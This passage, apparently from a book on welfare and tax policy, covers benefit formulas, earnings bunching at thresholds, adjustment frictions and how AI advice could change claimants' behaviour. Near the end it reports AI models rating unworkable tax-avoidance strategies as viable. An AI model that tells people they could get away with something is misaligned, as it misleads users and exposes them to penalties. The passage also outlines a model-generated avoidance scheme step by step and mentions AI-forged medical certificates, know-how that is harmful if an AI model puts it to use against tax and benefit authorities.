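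But keeping a formula secret only prevents manipulation by people who can't get hold of it. In Colombia the danger came from officials who had to be taught the formula to do their jobs. Camacho and Conover found slightly less manipulation in places with more newspaper readers and community organizations, which suggests that public scrutiny restrains officials, though the association was weak. Outsiders can't recalculate a suspicious score if they can't see the formula. Claimants may also work out parts of a secret formula by comparing decisions with their neighbors or using a language model. Björkegren and colleagues recommend designing a formula to withstand manipulation even when an agency intends to keep it private, in case it leaks.

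Keeping the formula secret does not stop people from guessing what it measures. Some Indonesians hid televisions even though the formula ignored them. A household that wrongly thinks a better toilet or a cow would disqualify it from the benefit might needlessly go without one. Publishing the list of facts that count would at least prevent that.

Honest claimants have the most to lose from a secret rule. If an interviewer wrongly records a second motorbike, Sari needs to see both the entry and its weight to know that the mistake is why she was refused. Without them, she has little basis for an appeal. Björkegren and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. An agency could partly meet this need by showing each household its recorded answers and the facts that counted against it. That would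 reveal some of the formula, but mostly to people who have already given their answers.

Publishing a rule might also lead people to improve in ways that matter. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who uses two facts to choose among applicants. One of them, such as education, makes people more productive. The other is only more common among talented people, and anyone can copy it with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, the second fact helps talented applicants stand out, so they have less reason to study. Once the employer publishes the rule, everybody copies that fact and it stops being useful, so talented applicants have to study more to stand out. As a result, the employer can end up with better workers.

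The applicants bear the burden of the extra study, and Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the employer gains from publishing, the applicants would prefer secrecy. The argument also depends on the rule rewarding something worth having, so it could apply to a loan score that rewards repaying debts or a benefit that requires training. The argument reverses for a test of need, where a family qualifies by having less. If Sari's government published a formula that counted a modern toilet against her, the cheapest way to improve her chances without lying would be to go without one.

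The reason to publish a poverty score's formula is that households can then find errors and appeal. How much accuracy is lost by publishing depends on which facts the score uses. Households can do little with the formula except check it if most of the weight is on brick walls and children with birth certificates, but if most of it is on televisions and livestock, families near the line would learn what to hide. An agency can lower the weights on those items before publishing, accepting a score that is slightly less accurate on paper.

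## Estimating how fast people adjust

Some responses to a rule can happen on the day it starts, while others can take years. A family can hide a television minutes before an interviewer arrives, but a part-time cleaner who wants longer hours may have to wait until her employer has more offices to clean. So a forecaster who knows only how many people will eventually respond can still get the first few budgets badly wrong.

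### Growth and decay

If people could change their incomes freely, the pile-up of incomes at a new threshold would reach its full size in the first year and vanish as soon as the government abolished the threshold. A delay in forming or disappearing is a sign of friction, and economists use the length of the delay to estimate how fast people adjust.

A pile-up that is shrinking after a threshold is removed is easier to interpret than one that is still growing. While a pile-up is growing, the analyst has to guess how large it will become, which depends on the elasticity. Once the threshold is gone, nobody has a tax reason to stay there, so the pile-up should shrink to zero whatever the elasticity is. But the people at an old threshold managed to get there, so most of them knew the rule and had some control over their pay, and they probably adjust faster than the rest of the population.

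### Cyprus moves its thresholds three times

Cyprus did not link its tax thresholds to inflation, and incomes were growing quickly, so the government raised the thresholds in 2004, 2007 and 2008. The marginal rates above them stayed the same.

| Years | 20 percent starts at | 25 percent starts at | 30 percent starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9,000 pounds | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| 2004–2006 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
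| 2007 | 10,750 | 15,750 | 20,600 |
| 2008–2010 | 11,413 | 16,388 | 21,246 |

Mavrokonstantis and Seibold measured the excess mass at these kinks every year. Wage earners bunched mainly at the lowest kink and the self-employed at the highest. The figures below for 2003 and 2008 are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Excess mass | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
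| Wage earners at 10,000 pounds | 0.06 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Self-employed at 20,000 pounds | 1.02 | 3.51 | 6.49 | 8.27 | 2.72 | 0.05 |

Both pile-ups grew for as long as the kink existed, then took two years to disappear. Most of the wage earners still at 10,000 pounds in 2007 had also been there in 2006. Those who left usually ended up well above the old threshold. This is what one would expect if moving has a fixed cost, because a small move would not be worth the trouble.

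Other thresholds fit the pattern less well. At 12,000 pounds, the excess mass was 1.04 in 2003, 1.07 in the year after the kink had gone and still 0.65 a year later. The kink at 10,750 pounds lasted only one year but produced an excess mass of about 1.5, which disappeared the next year. At 11,413 pounds, the excess mass reached 2.31 immediately and grew no further. People who had already followed the threshold twice may have found it easier to do so again, although the tax records can't confirm this.

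Wage earners did not bunch at the other two one-year kinks, at 15,750 and 20,600 pounds. The kinks' short duration probably doesn't explain this, because wage earners also didn't bunch at the 20,000-pound kink, which lasted three years. The marginal rate rose by only 5 points there, compared with 20 points at the lowest kink, but by the bunching formula an elasticity of just 0.04 would still have produced an excess mass of about 1. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold suggest that better-paid Cypriots more often had rigid, unionized jobs, but where nobody bunched, they could not distinguish high adjustment costs from a low elasticity. Their estimates of adjustment cost and speed therefore come only from the thresholds where wage earners responded.

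To estimate the adjustment cost, they modeled people who move only if the gain exceeds a fixed cost, then looked for the cost and elasticity that best reproduced the rise and fall of the pile-ups. The estimated cost was €93 to €238 for wage earners, or about 0.5 to 1.5 percent of taxable income, and €12 to €38 for the self-employed. Joining a pile-up also seems to cost more than leaving one, because joining requires hitting a particular income, while people can often leave just by accepting the next raise. When they let the two costs differ in the model, the estimates for wage earners were about €218 to join and €37 to €74 to leave.

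By their estimate, friction held back up to 67 percent of workers in the first year and almost none by the third. That estimate uses the standard model, which assumes that bunchers came down from higher incomes, but 79 percent of new bunchers at 10,000 pounds had earned less than that the year before. If the model instead assumes that they came up from lower incomes, the first-year share falls to 3 to 8 percent. That version does not fit the people who left the old threshold as well, because it predicts that they would have stopped closer to it. The 67 percent is best treated as the top of a wide range.

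### An earnings limit that ends at 70

US Social Security reduces the pensions of some people who keep working. In the 1990s, a claimant aged 65 to 69 lost $1 of benefit for every $3 earned above an exempt amount, and the rule stopped applying at 70. Claimants could recover some of the lost money later through a larger pension, but many evidently treated the rule as a tax, since their earnings bunched at the exempt amount.

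In *Estimating Adjustment Frictions Using Nonlinear Budget Sets*, Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2020) followed employees in a 1 percent sample of Social Security records. Bunching at the threshold was still clearly visible at ages 70 and 71, after the rule had stopped applying. Part of the bunching at 70 could come from people with late birthdays, who faced the rule for most of that year, but this can't explain the bunching at 71. People could foresee turning 70, but they did not start moving away from the threshold in advance.

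"Estimating Adjustment Frictions Using Nonlinear Budget Sets" estimates an adjustment cost of about $280 and an elasticity of 0.35, with full adjustment after three years. The usual bunching method, which ignores that cost, gives an average elasticity of 0.19.

A rule change in 1990 shows that ignoring friction can also push the estimate up. For people aged 65 and over, the government lowered the benefit reduction from 50 cents to 33 cents per dollar. According to a manuscript version of *Estimating Earnings Adjustment Frictions* (Gelber, Jones and Sacks, 2019), the pile-up among people aged 66 to 68 hardly changed that year and shrank only later. An analyst using only the 1990 data would attribute the old pile-up to the new, weaker incentive and calculate an elasticity of 0.58.

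### Why people ignore small thresholds

A cost of $280 can matter even to someone earning $20,000 a year, because the gain from adjusting to a kink is often smaller. Suppose the marginal tax rate rises from 20 to 30 percent at $20,000 and workers have an elasticity of 0.35. The bunching formula implies that the largest cut in earnings anyone would make to reach the threshold is $875, from $20,875.

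If she makes that move, she gives up $612.50 of take-home pay, because she keeps 70 cents of each dollar above the line. In return she gets free time. The first dollar she stops earning frees time worth 80 cents to her, and the last frees time worth 70 cents, so the time is worth about $656 altogether. She comes out $44 ahead. As a formula:

gain from moving = ½ × rise in marginal tax rate × cut in earnings

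A bigger rise in the tax rate also makes people want to cut their earnings by more, so doubling the rise quadruples the gain.

| Rise in marginal tax rate at $20,000 | Largest cut in earnings | Gain from making it | Worth a cost of $280? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $875 | $44 | No |
| 20 points | $1,750 | $175 | No |
| 30 points | $2,625 | $394 | Yes |

Even with a 30-point rise, many people don't change their earnings. A worker who would otherwise earn $20,500 gains only about $136 by cutting earnings to $20,000. The gain is less than $280 for anyone who would otherwise earn between $20,000 and about $21,200, so if incomes are evenly spread, nearly half the people who would bunch without friction don't.

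Gelber and colleagues ran a similar calculation for the earnings test. In their simulation, cutting the marginal tax rate above the exempt amount by 50 percentage points raises earnings by 23.4 percent within a year, while a cut of 17.22 percentage points or less has no effect. The smaller cuts have no effect because the simulation gives everyone the same adjustment cost. In practice, some people can change their hours with a phone call, so a small response is more likely than none.

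These models also compare the one-time cost with a single year's gain. A worker who paid $280 once to gain $44 every year would be ahead after about six and a half years, so a patient person might adjust to a small kink if she expected it to last.

The gain from adjusting is far larger at a cliff. Dana has $3,100 more to spend at $32,000 than at $33,000, so a cost of $280 would not stop her. Yet most British employees with a clear reason to move below the old payroll tax notch stayed above it. Many of them must have faced an obstacle larger than $280 or not known they could gain by moving.

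### Waiting for the employer

Germany's "mini-jobs" provide a test in which ignorance of the rules was unlikely to be the main obstacle to adjusting. More than 7 million people had mini-jobs in 2010. These workers pay no income tax or social security contributions if they earn no more than a monthly limit, but above the limit they owe tax on all their earnings. The government raised the limit from €325 to €400 in April 2003 and to €450 in January 2013. Every firm with a mini-job worker received an information sheet before each change, and people commonly called the jobs "400-euro jobs".

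Gudgeon and Trenkle (2024), in *The Speed of Earnings Responses to Taxation*, studied married women whose husbands earned around the national average. These women faced a large notch and worked about 10 hours a week, so most had room to work more. Those at the old limit should have raised their earnings as soon as the limit moved, but 38 percent of the old pile-up remained in the first year after the 2003 reform, and it took until about 2010 to disappear. In the first year after the 2013 reform, 52 percent remained.

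The slower start in 2013 fits the idea of a fixed cost, since moving up to the new limit was worth only €50 a month instead of €75. After that, the pile-up shrank faster than it had in the 2000s. Unemployment was lower by then, and Germany's first national minimum wage, in 2015, may also have raised some women's pay.

More than 94 percent of the women who reached the new limit in the first year after the 2003 reform did so without changing employer, so the employer's need for labor is important. A cleaning firm with a fixed number of offices can't give all its cleaners more hours at once, and some have to wait until a colleague leaves. A firm that is winning new contracts can offer more hours immediately and avoid the cost of hiring.

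Gudgeon and Trenkle tested this in three ways. Workers were more likely to move up at workplaces that hired new mini-jobbers after the reform, at those whose spending on other staff was growing, and at those whose earlier history predicted more hiring. They adjusted for differences in occupation, industry, region and workplace size. The results are still correlations, and growing firms may attract people who are keener to work longer.

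They estimate that the share stuck at the old limit would have been up to 10 to 15 percentage points lower in the first years if labor demand had not held people back. Labor demand therefore explains a substantial part of the delay, but less than half of the first-year figure. They put the total adjustment cost in the first year at €415 to €483, roughly a month's pay in a mini-job.

### Learning from the neighbors

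Knowledge of a rule can take much longer than three years to spread. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) traces this spread for the EITC, the American wage supplement. Most eligible families know the credit exists, but far fewer know which income brings the largest refund. The paper measures local knowledge by the share of claimants with children who reported self-employment income and total earnings right at that point. In 2008 the share was below 0.5 percent in most parts of North and South Dakota and above 5 percent in parts of Texas and Florida.

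The credit's structure has changed little since 1996, but bunching nearly tripled by 2009. Bunching started at about the same level in areas with many claimants per square mile as in areas with few, then became more common where there were many. This suggests that people passed information to each other, although the areas also differ in other ways.

People who moved provide a better test. Those who went from an area with middling bunching to one in the top tenth closed 53 percent of the gap with their new neighbors in the first year. Movers' refunds rose by $60 for each percentage point by which bunching was higher in the new area. People who moved to areas with less bunching kept bunching, and their refunds hardly changed. If local enforcement or attitudes to cheating explained the differences between areas, people should have changed their behavior in both directions. Differences in knowledge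 fit the pattern better, because people keep what they know when they move.

Some movers may have found a well-informed tax preparer instead of learning the rule themselves. But even people who fill in their own returns bunch more in areas where more people use preparers, so some of the knowledge seems to spread beyond the preparers' clients.

Chetty and colleagues confirmed with audit data that most of this bunching is misreporting, so it shows how fast misreporting spreads. Wages changed too, though less visibly. A first child makes a family eligible for a much larger credit, and after the birth, earnings moved toward the incomes with the largest refunds, more so in well-informed areas. The implied elasticity in the range where the credit rises with earnings was 0.21 for the whole country and 0.58 in the best-informed tenth of areas.

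### What a short study misses

The American and Cypriot models both assume that some people get a free chance to adjust each year, perhaps because a suitable job comes up or somebody explains the rule. Everyone else has to pay the full adjustment cost or wait. The pile-up in any year is then a mixture:

pile-up = (share still facing the cost × pile-up if everyone faced it) + (share who have had a free chance × pile-up without friction)

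Suppose 1,000 people would eventually bunch at the 30-point kink in the example above, and 540 of them would find it worth paying $280 to adjust. In one set of the Cypriot estimates, 62 percent of people still face the cost in the first year, 28 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. About 715 people would then bunch in the first year, 871 in the second and 991 in the third. At the 10-point kink, where nobody would pay $280, the numbers would be 380, 720 and 980 out of every 1,000 people who would eventually bunch. A one-year study would therefore measure 71 percent of the final response at the large kink and 38 percent at the small one.

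The table compares these estimates with the German results. The German rows are direct counts of how much of the old pile-up remained, while the others are model estimates of the share of people still facing the cost.

| Case | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypriot wage earners, standard model | 62–65% | 6–28% | 0–2% |
| US earnings test | 64% or more | 0–47% | 0% |
| German mini-jobs after 2003 | 38% | 29% | 25% |
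| German mini-jobs after 2013 | 52% | 34% | 18% |

For Germany, Gudgeon and Trenkle estimate a long-run elasticity of 0.33 and calculate that a study comparing earnings one year after the reform would have found about half that. A government that relied on the one-year figure would underestimate both how much more people would work under a higher limit and how much harm a badly placed limit would eventually do.

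Gelber and colleagues conclude that the three years researchers often allow after a tax reform were long enough to capture the full response in their case. That seems reasonable for people who have already shown they know the rule and can change their hours. Three years is too short for German workers whose employers had no extra hours to offer, and much too short for a complicated credit whose details people were still learning after 13 years.

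### Why dates move faster than jobs

Some responses take only days. Australian parents and Danish employees only had to postpone a birth or a payment that was already coming, and they knew from the deadline exactly when to act. Ruth can contribute to a retirement account just as quickly, because she needs nobody's agreement.

Deadlines also affect the timing of house sales, even though these take longer to arrange than a bank transfer. Best and Kleven (2018) found in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* that market activity rose by 20 percent in the short run when Britain temporarily removed a 1 percent tax on property sales. In *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market*, they report that a lull after the tax returned reversed only 30 percent of the increase. So about 6 of every 20 extra sales would otherwise have happened in later months. A forecaster who measured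 the response only during the tax holiday would have counted those 6 as a lasting gain.

A worker who wants different hours may have to look for another job if her employer can't offer them. She may also have to arrange child care to match. None of this has a deadline, so she can put it off for another year without losing much, particularly if the threshold is small.

But even when each person can adjust quickly, the population may still respond slowly. The Cypriot self-employed could adjust easily, yet their pile-up took three years to build. Once an American with a cleaning business knows which income brings the largest tax credit, she can report it in a few minutes. For a response like that, the forecaster mainly has to estimate how long people will take to learn that figure.

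## Allowing for claimants who use AI

Some people take years to learn how a threshold works, and others never do. A claimant who asks an AI system about her own case might find out in minutes. To forecast what she does next, an analyst needs to know which obstacles good advice removes, which remain, and how often the advice is wrong. The closest measured example is a letter that Norway's benefits administration sent in 2015.

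### A letter that explained a limit

In January 2015, Norway changed the rules for people on disability benefits who also work. Previously, they could earn about $12,000 a year without losing any benefit. The new rules lowered that limit to about $8,000 and cut benefits by about 66 cents for each dollar earned above it. In a survey shortly before the change, most recipients knew that new rules were coming, but only about a third of those with earnings knew how the rules would affect them.

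In June the administration wrote to recipients whose pay so far suggested that they would pass the limit that year. It told them where the limit was, assured them that working more would always pay, and directed them to a website that calculated their income at different levels of earnings. Employers could correct their pay reports later, so some people never got a letter even though their final records met the test for one. Kostøl and Myhre (2021), in *Labor Supply Responses to Learning the Tax and Benefit Schedule*, used these people as a comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and years on the programme.

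Neither group bunched at the new limit in May. By December both did, but bunching was much larger among those who had received the letter, with an elasticity of 0.15 compared with 0.06 for those who hadn't. Kostøl and Myhre estimate that the elasticity would be about 0.3 without any friction, based on how many recipients had stayed in the dominated range of an earlier notch.

Suppose a marginal tax rate rises from 20 to 40 percent at $20,000. Rearranging the bunching formula gives the income response at each elasticity:

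income response = elasticity × 20,000 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = elasticity × 5,000

The last column of the table assumes that, without the kink, 100 people would have been in each $1,000 income band above the line.

| | Elasticity | Income response | People who bunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 0.06 | $300 | 30 |
| Letter | 0.15 | $750 | 75 |
| No friction | 0.30 | $1,500 | 150 |

A fifth of the potential bunchers respond without the letter, and half respond with it. If everyone received advice as effective as the letter, an agency that based its forecast on people without advice would have to multiply the predicted pile-up by two and a half. Multiplying by five would be too much, because most of the gap between 0.06 and the frictionless figure remained even with the letter.

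Kostøl and Myhre found that the letter really did lead people to work less. It lowered their monthly earnings by $195, a quarter of the earlier average, and reduced their contracted hours. The share with any earnings in a given month fell by 8.6 percentage points, which may include people who stopped for the year once they reached the limit. Only about 1 percent had income from self-employment, so they had little opportunity to misreport. Most of the effect lasted into 2016. The government paid about 66 cents more in benefits for each dollar that recipients no longer earned above the limit.

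### Applying the result to other people

The Norwegian recipients mostly worked part-time, and many had variable pay, so they could cut their hours more easily than full-time employees. Kostøl and Myhre found no clear difference between industries with more and less flexible hours, which is somewhat reassuring, but nearly everyone they studied had a small job.

The incentive was also unusually strong. By contrast, nobody would gain more than $150 by adjusting to the $20,000 kink in the example, so even people who understood the rule perfectly might not bother.

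Advice should matter most when a rule is new. In 2014, recipients who already faced a kink at the old limit had an elasticity of about 0.2 without a letter, and they had been on the programme for an average of 23 years. After the limit moved, their elasticity fell to 0.07. People might eventually have learned much of what was in the letter on their own, so AI advice could speed up the response to a new rule more than it enlarges the response to an old one.

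Other attempts to inform people have had mixed results. Kostøl and Myhre cite an American experiment in which tax preparers explained the EITC to their clients, which did not change the clients' earnings on average. In another experiment, a brochure about Social Security raised the share of older people in the labor force by 5 percent.

AI advice could have a larger or smaller effect than the Norwegian letter. An AI system can work through a claimant's own figures and answer follow-up questions, which a letter can't. But the letter came from the benefits office, reached people who had not asked for it, and contained the correct limit. Someone who doesn't suspect there is a limit may never ask a chatbot about it.

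### When people fear a cliff that isn't there

So far, advice has increased bunching because people underestimated the incentive. It could reduce bunching among people who overestimate the incentive. In a survey of 1,131 Americans, 74 percent agreed that a raise into a higher tax bracket could leave a person with less take-home pay because the higher rate would apply to all of their income. The US income tax doesn't work that way, but someone who believes it does has a strong reason to stay below the threshold.

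In *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake among older Americans who claim Social Security while working. In 2019, a claimant under 66 lost $1 of benefits for every $2 she earned above $17,640. Suppose her benefits are $12,000 a year and she earns $100 over the limit. She loses $50, but if she thinks the rule halves her whole benefit, she expects to lose $6,000.

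In tax records for 31 million people, almost all of the bunching was just below the limit. People who understood the kink but could not control their earnings exactly should have ended up on both sides. The pattern could also come from a strong dislike of losing any benefits, so Gelber and colleagues looked at who stopped working. Someone who believes in a cliff and finds it hard to cut her hours may quit. Someone who understands that the limit is a kink has no reason to quit, because being slightly over it costs her almost nothing.

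Gelber and colleagues compared people whose earnings at 61, before the rule applied to them, had been just above or just below the limit. At 63 and 64, those who had been just above it were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to be working. This small drop implies that a much larger share of people mistakenly believe in the cliff, because most people who believe in it would reduce their earnings rather than quit. With an adjustment cost of $280, that belief makes work about 2 percent less rewarding for someone near the limit. If everyone held it, employment near the limit would fall by about 1.5 points under the researchers' assumptions. They put a drop of 0.35 points into the formula, which implies that about 23 percent of people believe in the cliff.

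A lower adjustment cost of $160 gives 40 percent, and the low end of the statistical margin gives 5 to 8 percent. All these figures assume that employment responds very strongly to pay, with an elasticity of 1, which Gelber and colleagues chose to keep the estimated share low. With an elasticity of 0.25, a typical figure from earlier research that they cite, the 23 percent would become 92 percent and the 40 percent would become 160 percent, which is impossible. The study is good evidence that some people mistake the kink for a notch, but it does not establish how many.

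Accurate advice would give these people a reason to earn more. Earning just over the limit is enough to trigger the later increase in benefits that makes up for the withheld money, so a well-informed person might even aim to earn slightly more than the limit.

One forecast can combine the two kinds of mistake. If some people think crossing the $20,000 kink costs $3,000, they would avoid a dominated range of $3,750 ($3,000 ÷ 0.80). If everyone made this mistake and could adjust freely, at least 375 would bunch. Without advice, everyone else bunches at the rate of 30.

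| Share who fear a cliff | Bunching without advice | Bunching with accurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 75 |
| 10% | 65 | 75 |
| 20% | 99 | 75 |

Advice shrinks the pile-up if more than about 13 percent of people fear a cliff. Before introducing a rule, an agency could estimate that share by asking a few hundred people what they think would happen if they earned $100 more.

### How accurate is the advice?

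In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues (*Law And Order*, 2026) tested AI models on American tax returns for 2025 that professional accountants had prepared. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38 percent of the returns strictly right on its own and 66 percent when it could search the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 and 64 percent. Most individual lines were correct, but an error in one line can carry into every later line that depends on it.

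GPT-6 did far better when it first turned the tax forms into a computer program. After it corrected the program against a separate set of returns, the program got every return right. A claimant who types her figures into a chatbot may therefore get worse advice than one who uses a calculator built by the same model. The test covered calculating tax, not advising people what to do about it. But advising Ruth is mostly a matter of calculating her position at $62,600 and at $62,601.

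Advice also depends on what the claimant tells the system. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added contradictions to short tax cases, for example by stating that a couple filed both jointly and separately. Of the six models they tested, the four most accurate came within 10 percent of the right tax on about 90 percent or more of the original cases. When the facts conflicted, those four usually failed to detect the contradiction, giving the same answer as before in 63 to 76 percent of cases.

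The same four models caught 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them only to check the facts. These were not the strongest models available, and a developer could easily add such a check. Without it, a parent who describes herself as single and later mentions her husband's wages could get a confident answer for the wrong household. Even a 10 percent margin is too wide near a cliff because a single dollar can matter there.

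Eligible people who ask a model whether they qualify sometimes get the answer no. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with exceptions inside exceptions, including an invented set for certifying spacecraft crews. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases in that set wrong, each time by rejecting an eligible person. By April it got only about one wrong, under the same model name. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, so they had an interest in finding errors. Even so, the sudden improvement is a good reason to measure accuracy again shortly before making a forecast.

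Suppose 40 percent of the people near the $20,000 kink ask an AI system about it, and 90 percent of them get correct advice that works as well as the Norwegian letter. If the others respond as people did without the letter, the average income response is:

(0.36 × $750) + (0.64 × $300) = $462

This estimate is about halfway between an ordinary forecast and twice that forecast. It leaves out anyone who responds in the wrong direction because of wrong advice. It also rests on the assumption that people who ask for advice are typical, though they may be the most willing to change their hours.

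### A rise in applications and appeals

People already use AI in dealing with governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

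In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and handled the remaining steps themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges. Some began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they included a surge only if someone had already attributed it to AI. Officials can recognize AI-written prose in a long letter more easily than AI help with a short form, so the collection may miss people who used AI to complete an ordinary benefit application.

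These surges also don't show that people changed their incomes. Someone who appeals because a chatbot drafted the letter may have worked the same hours as before. The agency needs more staff to read the appeals, but the number of people with incomes just below its limit could stay the same.

### Rightful claims, legal planning and fraud

AI could tell Dana about a food benefit she has never claimed, show her how a pension contribution would keep her below the child-care limit, or produce a false pay slip for her. All three could raise the cost of a programme, but the false pay slip is the only one the government should try to stop by checking documents.

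Rightful claims could cost the most, because many budgets assume that some eligible people won't apply. Suppose 100,000 families qualify for a $3,000 benefit and 60 percent claim it, at a cost of $180 million. If AI helps raise that share to 75 percent, the benefit will cost $225 million, even if nobody changes their behavior in any other way. Another 15,000 families would then have a benefit to lose, so more may bunch below the limit.

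Cheap expertise could change behavior most through legal planning, which often requires only knowledge and a little money. Ruth can avoid almost all of her repayment by making a retirement contribution, if she learns of this option before the deadline. Heim and colleagues found stronger responses around her cliff in 2014 among people who paid a tax preparer. If AI gives everyone similar advice, the response through deductions could grow much more than the response through work.

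Tax planning for companies and wealthy people is harder, and the lawyers who do it can charge more than $1,000 an hour. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading AI models from 2025 on 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, removing one step at a time from a strategy and asking the models to supply it. At best, the models gave the right step slightly more than half the time.

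Researchers asked two models from 2024 to write complete tax strategies, giving them only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 that worked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It uses a shared investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other wins. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer can deduct most of the loss but owes tax on little of the gain.

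Models have become much more capable since then, so a forecaster should treat these results as the least that AI can do. Tax authorities could use the same ability to find loopholes before taxpayers do, although governments would then have to keep patching the law. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that searched possible company structures and rediscovered part of a scheme that multinationals had used to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

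The line between planning and abuse is not always clear. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models separately whether each strategy was "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis to potentially avoid penalties, and whether it was correct under the law. They then altered the strategies so that none could work. The three leading models still rated between 12 and 20 of the 36 as viable, though they rated none as correct. AI systems may therefore say yes too often when taxpayers ask whether they could get away with something.

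Schmitz and colleagues describe people in Brazil who have already committed fraud by using AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits. AI makes documents easier to forge, but most people may still not use forgeries, just as most American taxpayers never invented a dependent child. AI advice could also prevent accidental false claims, such as when couples who married in December mistakenly file as unmarried.

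### Obstacles that advice leaves in place

AI can spare claimants from having to understand a rule and, increasingly, from filling in forms, gathering documents and tracking deadlines. The table shows which obstacles AI can remove and which remain.

| What the person wants to do | How AI can help | What can still stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a benefit for the first time | Check whether she qualifies and draft the application | An interview in person, a difficult login or a missing document |
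| Pay into a retirement account to stay below a limit | Calculate the amount before the deadline | Not having the cash |
| Turn down shifts to stay below a limit | Track her earnings and warn her in time | An employer who needs her for the full week |
| Work more after a limit rises | Tell her about the new limit | An employer with no extra hours, or no child care |
| Marry, or live apart from a partner | Calculate the gain or loss | Her relationship, her children and a second rent |

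Employers' schedules may matter most when people respond by changing their work. Many workers in Germany were slow to adjust when the mini-job limit rose, even though the limit was common knowledge, so a chatbot would have had little to tell them. If many workers asked for the same change at once, employers might redesign the jobs, as they seem to have done around Denmark's top tax threshold, but that would take longer than getting an answer from a chatbot.

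Ruth needs $2,400 in cash to make her retirement contribution. A parent living from one paycheck to the next may not have it, even if the contribution would save her four times that amount. AI advice could therefore widen the gap between people with the cash to make such contributions and poorer people who can only cut their hours.

Family decisions will probably change least. Couples in the United States already respond only slightly to marriage penalties of thousands of dollars, and a more accurate calculation doesn't make living apart any easier. AI might have more effect on when couples marry, since they only need to know about the saving to move a wedding from December to January.

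Governments can also put obstacles back. They responded to 56 percent of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and in 17 percent they made applying harder, for example by restricting access. Fees and compulsory appointments are quick to introduce and reduce demand, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. A forecast that accounts only for AI making it easier to apply will be too high if the agency then requires everyone to apply in person.

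## Deciding how often a rule should change

If an agency plans to revise a rule once it sees how people respond, a forecast for one fixed version is only a first step. Each revision changes behavior again, and the new behavior becomes the data for the next revision. AI could speed up both the agency's revisions and people's responses, so the agency has to decide how often to revise the rule as well as what to change.

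### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Computer scientists call this loop performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) define a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Like designers who allow for manipulation, Perdomo and colleagues judge a rule by its errors on the data that appear once it is in use.

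In practice, developers handle the problem by retraining. They use a rule for a while, collect new data, fit the rule again and repeat. Suppose a job center predicts the chance that experienced jobseekers will find work within six months, and its staff put more effort into people with a high predicted chance. When the prediction is 50 percent, 70 percent of these jobseekers find work, and each extra point in the prediction raises that share by a tenth of a point. If the center predicts 70 percent, 72 percent find work. After retraining, it predicts 72 percent and 72.2 percent find work. Further retraining hardly changes the prediction.

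Retraining settles here because each correction is a tenth the size of the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles in general if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the most the population's data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. γ and β describe how the developer measures error. γ is how sharply the error curves upward as the rule moves away from the best fit, and β is how much the slope of that curve can change when the data or the rule change. If the rule predicts an average and the developer uses squared error, γ and β are equal. Retraining then settles if a one-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by less than one point.

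Thresholds can break this condition because a small change in a rule may change many people's behavior at once. Suppose an agency forecasts the share of claims with false expenses and audits heavily only if the forecast is at least half. Heavy audits stop all cheating and light audits stop none. After an honest year, the agency forecasts no cheating and audits lightly, so everyone cheats. It then forecasts that everyone will cheat and audits heavily, so nobody does. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which retraining makes the forecast alternate forever between two values and be completely wrong every time. A constant forecast of one half would also always be wrong, but the error would be half as large.

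Even if retraining settles, the result may not be the best rule. The job center's predictions settle at 72.2 percent, which is the share who find work. A formula that Perdomo and colleagues derive for a biased coin gives a slightly smaller average squared error for a prediction of 75 percent (0.2000 instead of 0.2006). Only 72.5 percent would find work, but the higher score would help a few more people into jobs and make the group's outcomes a little more predictable. For a mirror-image group with poor prospects, retraining would settle at 27.8 percent, but the error is smallest at 25 percent, and that lower score would keep a few people out of work. The rule with the smallest error, which this theory calls the best, can therefore differ from the one that does the most good.

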